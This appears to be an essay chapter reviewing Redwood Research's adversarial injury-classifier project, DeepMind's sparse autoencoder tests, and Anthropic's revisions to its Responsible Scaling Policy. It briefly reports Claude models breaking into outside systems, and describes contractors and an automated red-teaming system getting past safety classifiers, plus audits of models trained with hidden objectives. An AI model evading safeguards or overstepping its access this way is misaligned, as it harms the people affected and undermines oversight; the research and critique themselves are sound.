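The team announced its results in May 2022 as progress toward techniques that might make AI systems much less likely to deceive their developers. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues give the figures in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022).

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random test | 2 | 2 |
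| Harmless sentences wrongly rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time for a contractor to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to reject story sentences that described injuries. Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed to make it fail, but they still needed only minutes. On random stories, the classifier did no better than it had after ordinary training on labeled stories. The researchers attributed much of its reliability to a simple baseline, a very strict threshold that rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury. Because a story can continue in many ways, the system could reject a quarter of the harmless sentences without making the writing noticeably worse.

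The random test also had almost no power to detect an improvement. A classifier that misses two injuries on average will miss none about one time in seven by chance, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that adversarial training helped. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that measuring very reliable classifiers this way is expensive, and that their best and worst classifiers differed by one miss in 100,000 examples.

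In September 2022 Redwood Research published a second account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team reported that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated highly egregious failures, and that they "fell well short" of their target. One researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

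In follow-up checks, the team found that the classifier had hardly learned from its adversarial examples. At a 50% cut-off, it rated more than 99% of held-out adversarial examples as harmless, although people had labeled most such passages injurious. The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier detecting traces of the rewriting tool, which would not help against a different kind of attack.

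Redwood Research wrote that the tone of the first post had been "too positive," said it regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a note to the top of that post. The correction took four months, while D.A.R.E. took fifteen years to replace its lessons. It came partly in response to outside criticism. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, recalls that "a bunch of people yelled at us." He attributes the original tone to pressure to look strong and competent while Redwood was competing for staff with Anthropic, then a new AI company. Pritchett's model of advocates who need support predicts this behavior, although Redwood was trying to impress future employees more than voters.

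In late 2021, before the results were out, Redwood's leaders decided that the project had gone well, so they split the organization between more adversarial training and a new line of research. Shlegeris now calls that judgment "perhaps a little premature."

### Why Redwood did not call it a negative result

In the same post where it admitted the failure, Redwood Research said it had not shown that adversarial training fails. It thought its own choices could explain the result, and listed several of them.

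The team had paid contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody's throat had been slit the day before. The classifier never trained on injuries like exploding eyes, so it was unlikely to catch them. The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks. With 304 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the classifier was probably too small to learn much from a few thousand examples.

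The task was also a problem because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding that a passage involved an injury. The team cared about AI systems that knowingly do harm, and using a bigger model might have improved the score without helping anyone understand such systems. The team proposed counting only vivid injuries in future, since a model has to understand injuries to describe one vividly.

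Redwood suspected an implementation failure but could not rule out a theory failure. Rossi warned about this kind of claim, but Redwood's version is better than most because it named the mistakes, so another team could correct them and see whether the filter improved. Redwood also concluded from the result that researchers should not expect to achieve robustness "easily" while making many mistakes. The team then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. According to an adviser, the work made less progress than the team wanted, and they stopped after several months. This was a limited further test of Redwood's explanation, and the method still fell short.

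Outside critics were harsher. In 2023 they called the failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models withstand adversaries. On a standard image-recognition benchmark, the best known defense still got fewer than half the pictures right after barely perceptible changes. Redwood's task was harder because its attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading earlier work properly.

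An academic who had advised Redwood replied that anyone can tell a convincing story like this about an ambitious project once it has failed. People had warned the adviser off several projects that later succeeded. By this account, Redwood chose a good problem but was too slow to notice that its approach was not working, partly because it did not know the literature and lost weeks to a problem others had already described.

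The adviser is right that one failure does not prove the project was a bad bet. But the earlier defenses had failed before Redwood began, so taking them into account isn't hindsight. Those failures were a reason to expect another and to look for it early and with little effort, which is compatible with trying. The two sides ended up fairly close. The critics clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem, and the adviser said that the follow-up work should have stopped after a month or two.

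Shlegeris and Greenblatt reach a similar view in their 2026 conversation. Shlegeris thinks the project went "surprisingly badly" and that Redwood should have assumed its first paper would be poor, started with a month-long project and published sooner. He also asked an Anthropic researcher whether the work had helped with the company's constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests to chatbots. It had not helped much, although the two projects were very similar.

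### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Redwood's new line of research was interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. DeepMind also had an interpretability team, and by 2025 much of its work concerned sparse autoencoders.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. One number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the list directly tells a researcher little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum:

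x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a direction that should stand for one concept, such as legal terminology, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present. Training brings the sum as close to x as possible while keeping almost every z at zero. There are many more features (pairs of d and z) than numbers in x. One common setup for a small Google model has 73,728 features, 32 for every number in x. If the method works, a researcher can tell what the model is representing from the few active features.

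Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers can't directly check whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are right. They had mostly judged the method by how well the features added up to the model's original activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed a more demanding test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something possible today. The team looked for a task "that can be described without making any reference to interpretability" and compared sparse autoencoders with well-made simple alternatives. Beating the alternatives would be best, but coming close in a different way would also be encouraging.

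Smith and colleagues chose to detect users with harmful intentions. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the model's internal activations by a weight, adds up the results and labels the request harmful if the total is high enough. Training one takes labeled examples and very little computing. The sparse alternative did the same with only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, but thought a probe built from a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar data because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

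They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2, an openly available Google model, using harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the alarming ones came with a harmless instruction, such as counting the words. The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

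The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the sparse probe fitted the familiar data but did worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

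To find the source of the gap, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. This probe scored 0.048 lower on the new data than a probe trained on x, so the autoencoder was losing information that mattered for the task.

The test was tilted against sparse autoencoders in two ways. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the sparse probe could at best have tied it, and the task could show a weakness in sparse autoencoders but hardly an advantage. The team had also used sparse autoencoders to clean the data. One of the most useful features responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless requests included questions. They fixed this before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

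### What the team stopped and what it kept

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and try other directions, such as comparing two versions of a model or studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept the method as a tool, particularly for exploring odd behavior and debugging data, but doubted it would transform the field and suspected that the field had put too much effort into it.

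The researchers would have found the result disheartening, but not sufficient on its own. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used the method to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior, and the few clear wins over a baseline were mostly on narrow tasks. The researchers' argument was that if the method were a big step forward, people should not have had to search so long for a task where it wins.

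The team listed several possible explanations for its result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. Or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true. They said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, so, like Redwood, they could not tell whether the theory or the implementation had failed. They stopped anyway, which is reasonable, because a team deciding how to spend its time needs only to judge that its other options are better.

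They also said they might return to the method if they saw an especially important and tractable research direction or significant progress on its core problems. Neither condition is measurable, but anyone who claims to have fixed the method can check whether it matches the linear probe's score on the harmful-intent test.

The negative result is more credible because the team, like Mobarak with the migration loans, had a stake in the method it was testing. In 2024 the team had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders that other researchers used.

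### The evidence since

A broader test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), appeared at almost the same time and was presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. Its authors included two members of the DeepMind team, so the two results are not fully independent.

The researchers simulated a practitioner choosing from a set of tools. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They repeated this with sparse probes added to the set. If sparse autoencoders were useful, the extra option should have raised the average score. In normal conditions, the procedure chose the sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder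 in ways that should have favored a small set of meaningful features. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer rare, flipped up to half the labels or changed the kind of text. The sparse probes still gave no overall advantage.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe several promising results that did not hold up. When sparse probes could use every word of a text instead of only the last, they beat the baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the baseline still used only one word, and when the researchers gave it the whole text too, the figure dropped to 8.7%. Sparse probes also seemed to win on very noisy data, but only when the researchers chose the better method by its score on the test data, which is the same mistake as choosing a trial's outcome after seeing the results. The advantage disappeared when they chose on separate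 data. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and learned how much strong baselines matter.

A reader raised a good objection in the discussion that followed. The study examined only one layer of the model, so even an ideal autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe. If a concept is not clearly represented in that layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak clues, while a sparse probe has only a few features to work with. Someone replied that they agreed but expected this to make little difference. Another participant thought the results hardly mattered to anyone who uses autoencoders only to discover unexpected concepts, since probing starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind.

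*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) questioned the usual ways of scoring sparse autoencoders. The team built artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could check how many each autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well. The fourth recovered 43%. Reproducing the data well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the real concepts.

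The researchers then compared trained autoencoders on real language models with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored about as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on making precise edits to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

These figures are less damning than they sound. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always about 90 degrees apart, so a 37-degree limit still allows a good deal of learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the scores fell further. On precise edits, for example, the frozen version scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues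 call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm."

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can help researchers notice things nobody was looking for. The question-mark feature is a small example. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that picked out sentences wrongly labeled as grammatical in a well-known dataset. They later got the same result from ordinary probes, but Kantamneni and Engels say the existing tools for sparse autoencoders made the work considerably easier. Saving researchers time is a benefit, though none of these studies measured it.

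Anthropic published a more ambitious example in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders along with other techniques. Safety researchers would want to use sparse autoencoders for similar work. But the successful teams also had access to the model's training data, and the researchers did not compare similar teams with and without sparse autoencoders, so it is unclear how much the autoencoders helped.

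In December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The release is consistent with the March announcement, in which the team had said it would keep the method in its toolkit. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, a change to the way autoencoders learn that Smith and colleagues had singled out as promising. This seems to be a revision rather than a rebranding, because the old failure is on record and the new version differs in substance. Still, the release is a large investment in a method that the same team had thought was overfunded. Running the harmful-intent test again on the new autoencoders would show how much the change in training helped.

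### An admission without a record

Both cases left other researchers something to work with, including numbers, examples and a list of suspected mistakes, but some failures leave much less. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt describe interpretability work at Redwood in which Greenblatt tried to work out how small language models choose between "is" and "was." He found many small, entangled rules that nobody could write down simply. Redwood also devised a way to score explanations of model behavior, and existing explanations scored badly. Shlegeris says these results changed Redwood's view of the field, but most of Greenblatt's work was never published.

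The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, admitted failure more frankly but published even less evidence. In 2017 it began a research push, most of it private, to find new foundations for AI that people could keep aligned with their intentions, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed," in the sense that he and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether the implementation was to blame. This was important information for donors and potential recruits, and few organizations are so direct. But the judgment rested on two people losing hope, and outsiders could not see what they had tried, so another group could unknowingly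 repeat the attempt. MIRI kept the work private because its results might speed up dangerous AI, which is a fair reason to withhold a promising method but a weaker reason to withhold a description of a failed one.

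## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: revising a safety commitment in public

MIRI announced a failure without publishing the work behind it. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up a central part of its safety policy in February 2026, it published the old text, the new text and its reasons. The old policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic never had to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have done so. Defenders think the company corrected a mistake, and critics think it dropped a promise that was about to become expensive to keep.

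### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund (2026) for the research organization GovAI, describes the policy as the first safety framework of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have in place a matching set of safeguards, called an "AI Safety Level" (ASL). For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, which included stronger defenses against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.) If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic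 would pause development and deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it had promised to wait for safeguards for the most dangerous models that nobody had specified. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

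Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main changes and usually gives a reason for them.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance; longer gaps between full assessments | Fixed tests could miss new risks, and the old schedule rushed the testers |
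| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly change the risk |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals added | One company cannot make the industry safe by itself |
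| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that automates AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
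| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research-automation threshold revised again; the complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | The threshold is hard to define, and some details are too sensitive for a growing company |

Anthropic has also admitted breaking its own rules. In an October 2024 review, still posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal, and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

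Anthropic changed several requirements shortly before they would have mattered. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May it activated ASL-3 for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

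We would expect this pattern if Anthropic moved each goal as it came within reach. But people also tend to examine a rule most closely just before they have to follow it, and may only then notice its faults. Anthropic gave a reason each time. It also published a sabotage risk report on its newest model, much like the one AI R&D-4 would have required, although it had judged the model to be below that threshold.

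### What Anthropic said had worked

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained how it had expected the policy to make AI safer. The policy was supposed to make Anthropic treat safeguards as a condition of releasing models, and to encourage other companies to copy it. Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold was supposed to persuade companies and governments that the danger was real. Governments were then supposed to be ready to help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone.

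Anthropic says the first two expectations came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish such frameworks.

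The other two did not. Anthropic had expected that a model would either clearly cross a threshold or clearly fall short of it. Instead, its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish, a problem that evaluations of D.A.R.E. shared. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but its own doubt made "a weak external case" for asking others to act. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their focus toward competitiveness and growth.

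Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

This is a candid account by the standards of most companies, but Anthropic wrote the list after it knew the results and does not compare them with any target set in 2023. The claim about imitation is hard to check because nobody knows what OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have published without Anthropic's example. The claim about safeguards is stronger, but if the old policy led Anthropic to build its filters, it did so through a rule that could delay a release until safeguards were ready, and version 3.0 weakened that rule.

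### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but security that could stop hackers working for a government is now only a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if there are signs that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

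- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic thinks likely. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies, but says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

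The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its view of how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty" and the other risks as very low.

### Was it a promise?

Many critics had seen the pause as the point of the policy. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses resisting the Sirens. The same critic remembered employees saying that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, and wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. On this view, a commitment to pause means little if the company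 can rewrite it as soon as pausing looks unattractive. Critics also pointed out that some of the people deciding had a financial interest in the company's growth.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded part of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he agreed that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also said he had never expected a completely new kind of policy to change only in its details.

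The exception in the old policy does support Karnofsky, but it allowed Anthropic to respond to a competitor that was passing a threshold without proper safeguards, which Anthropic did not claim had happened. Its stated worry is that a careful developer will pause while careless ones go ahead. It acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the commitment based on a forecast.

Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to disclose an unacceptably high risk and then justify releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. They argue that if no company can safely slow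 down alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

### The case for the revision

Anthropic argues that if one company pauses, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. This argument holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges the difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

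A better-supported argument is that the old rules distorted safety work. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Campbell's trapped administrators hid bad results for much the same reason. The 2023 policy's three-month testing schedule also took time that teams could have spent improving the tests, but Anthropic fixed that in 2024 by lengthening the schedule, and it kept the pause. Dropping the pause removes the reason to understate a danger, but it also removes the rule critics most wanted, that a finding of danger would stop a release.

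Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause when the time came, but fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Their view of the revision improved as they studied it. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

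Anthropic does well on the first three of the four questions that separate a revision from a rebranding, since it stated the old claim, gave evidence about it and changed the policy in substance. The fourth question, what result would count against the new version, is harder to answer. The test proposed by Barkett and colleagues also gives a mixed result. Anthropic cites new evidence about its thresholds, which suggests learning, but it also cites what its competitors might do, which would count as a sign of drift under that test.

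### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Some of the results that would count against version 3.0 are missed goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic (2026) publishes on its website. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it cannot achieve it. Under version 3.4 of the policy, each Risk Report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals.

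The Roadmap is closer to a failure record than anything else in this section, because Anthropic keeps the old wording. When it completes or significantly changes a goal, it archives the earlier version with the date, the target and often how confident it was. A reader can therefore compare each outcome with the original promise, as the COMPare team did with medical trials. Anthropic also logged 12 updates between April and October 2026, one of which corrected a mistyped date. Its *Previous goals* (2026) includes the four in this table and a set of policy proposals that the company counted as finished in July.

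| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find more weaknesses in its safeguards than paid outsiders do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Start "moonshot" security research | April 1, 2026 | High | Two projects started by April 2; a deadline for one later moved by four and a half months |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29; Anthropic set no further goal |
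| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Moderate overall, high for some parts | Retired October 19, 2026 |

Anthropic attacks its own safeguards to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming, and runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of building an internal red-teaming method that matched or beat all its bounty participants together. To decide whether it had succeeded, it said it would write a report judging whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

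By October it had built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from bounties held between April and September. For each question, the system had to get past three generations of the filters that block biological weapons requests, which gave 24 comparisons with the best human submissions. The system won 23 and tied one. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

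Of the four goals, this one has the best success criterion because it sets a baseline to beat, unlike the reliability target in Redwood's injury project. The wording "more substantial in aggregate" left Anthropic room for interpretation, but the result of 23 wins and no losses is fairly unambiguous. However, the original goal also covered chemical weapons, and Anthropic reports a comparison only for biological ones. It has promised a fuller account.

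Anthropic planned to explore "moonshot" security projects, which were unusual ways to protect its models against the best-funded attackers. By April 2 it had chosen two. One was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security measures, such as isolated networks, with a first phase due on May 15. The other was "provable inference," a way of signing a model's outputs so that anyone could verify which weights had produced them and detect whether an intruder had altered the model.

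On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the secure prototype to September 30. It said it had shifted people to a broader security effort, which it thought would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal but had not concentrated on the physical security controls in the original plan. By then it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, and it did not explain what had eased its earlier doubts.

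Anthropic also reported a working prototype for the signing project, which it now calls "inference verification." It explained that there are several ways to be confident that nobody has tampered with the outputs, and that the old name suggested a narrower approach than it needed. The reason is sensible, and the archive still shows the old name. But the original aim was to sign outputs "reliably, provably," and the new account drops "provably" without stating whether the prototype provides a proof or whether Anthropic tried for one and failed.

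Some customers pay for Anthropic to keep none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised a report on the problem by April 1 and finished it on March 29. It had also promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. On May 5 it announced that it would not, because it was already working on a major project to change its practices and "other internal processes" would keep that work moving.

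Anthropic did everything it promised, but the goal was only to write a report, which readers cannot see. The explanation also fits poorly with the purpose of the Roadmap, which Anthropic set up because it believed public goals would force it to do work that internal priorities might push aside.

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic's goal was to keep the public text up to date, check samples of training data for material that contradicted it, and assess Claude's behavior with tools that included interpretability. Anthropic also promised to test these assessments thoroughly, for instance by seeing whether they could catch models deliberately trained to misbehave.

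In July, Anthropic changed its rule for updating the text. It had promised to publish a new version within 90 days of any relevant internal update, but now the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, though the change can give it more time to publish.

In October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the Constitution public and current and had used interpretability in its assessments. It had tested those assessments, "though not as extensively as we had intended." It had stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent repeat also flagged nothing.

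Dropping a check that adds nothing is a good use of a negative result, and Anthropic did better than most by saying so in public. But a check can find nothing new because the other reviews are thorough, or because it is bad at finding problems. Anthropic could have told which by planting examples that plainly broke the Constitution in the training data under review and counting how many the check found. It tested its assessments of Claude's behavior in a similar way. It does not report doing this for the training data, or how much data it sampled, so the result does not show whether the check was unnecessary or ineffective.

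Retiring the goal also left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. The same page still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place before AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027. The gap came at an awkward time, because Anthropic had spent the autumn publishing assessments of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems.

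### Who does the grading

Anthropic sets the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to leave out of the public version. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework." In the archive, Anthropic labels every goal completed or retired and none "missed" or "failed," even though it says it did not carry out one of them as fully as it had intended.

Several groups could challenge these grades. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted Roadmap, and staff can report policy violations anonymously. Once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic also began working with independent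 evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. These evaluators seem well placed to grade the Roadmap, because outsiders can compare the wording of archived entries but cannot inspect a prototype or a training sample.

### What California requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

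The law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it explains why, and a vague reason could satisfy the rule. Still, the rule would prohibit the simplest kind of rebranding, in which a company removes a commitment from its website without comment.

Anthropic meets the law's requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The legal duty to justify changes therefore applies most clearly to the compliance framework. Anthropic's own rule for the voluntary policy is to publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. This is faster than the law requires, but the rule doesn't oblige Anthropic to give reasons, though it usually has. Because companies can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks under the law, they may be tempted to keep their boldest promises in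 documents the law doesn't cover.

### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

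Outside forecasters think the delay will do little to slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

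Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure does not independently confirm Lifland's.

Anthropic wanted six weeks to strengthen its defenses and improve its next model's alignment, and these estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive have no bearing on whether it will succeed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised the more basic doubt that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and be spending the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway, which outsiders have no way to check.

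The delay weakens the claim that a company cannot slow down alone and stay competitive. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, though perhaps for other reasons. A long pause would hurt the company far more, but a company could instead promise a delay of a fixed length. Williams and Freund had considered only whether Anthropic should keep or drop an open-ended promise to pause.

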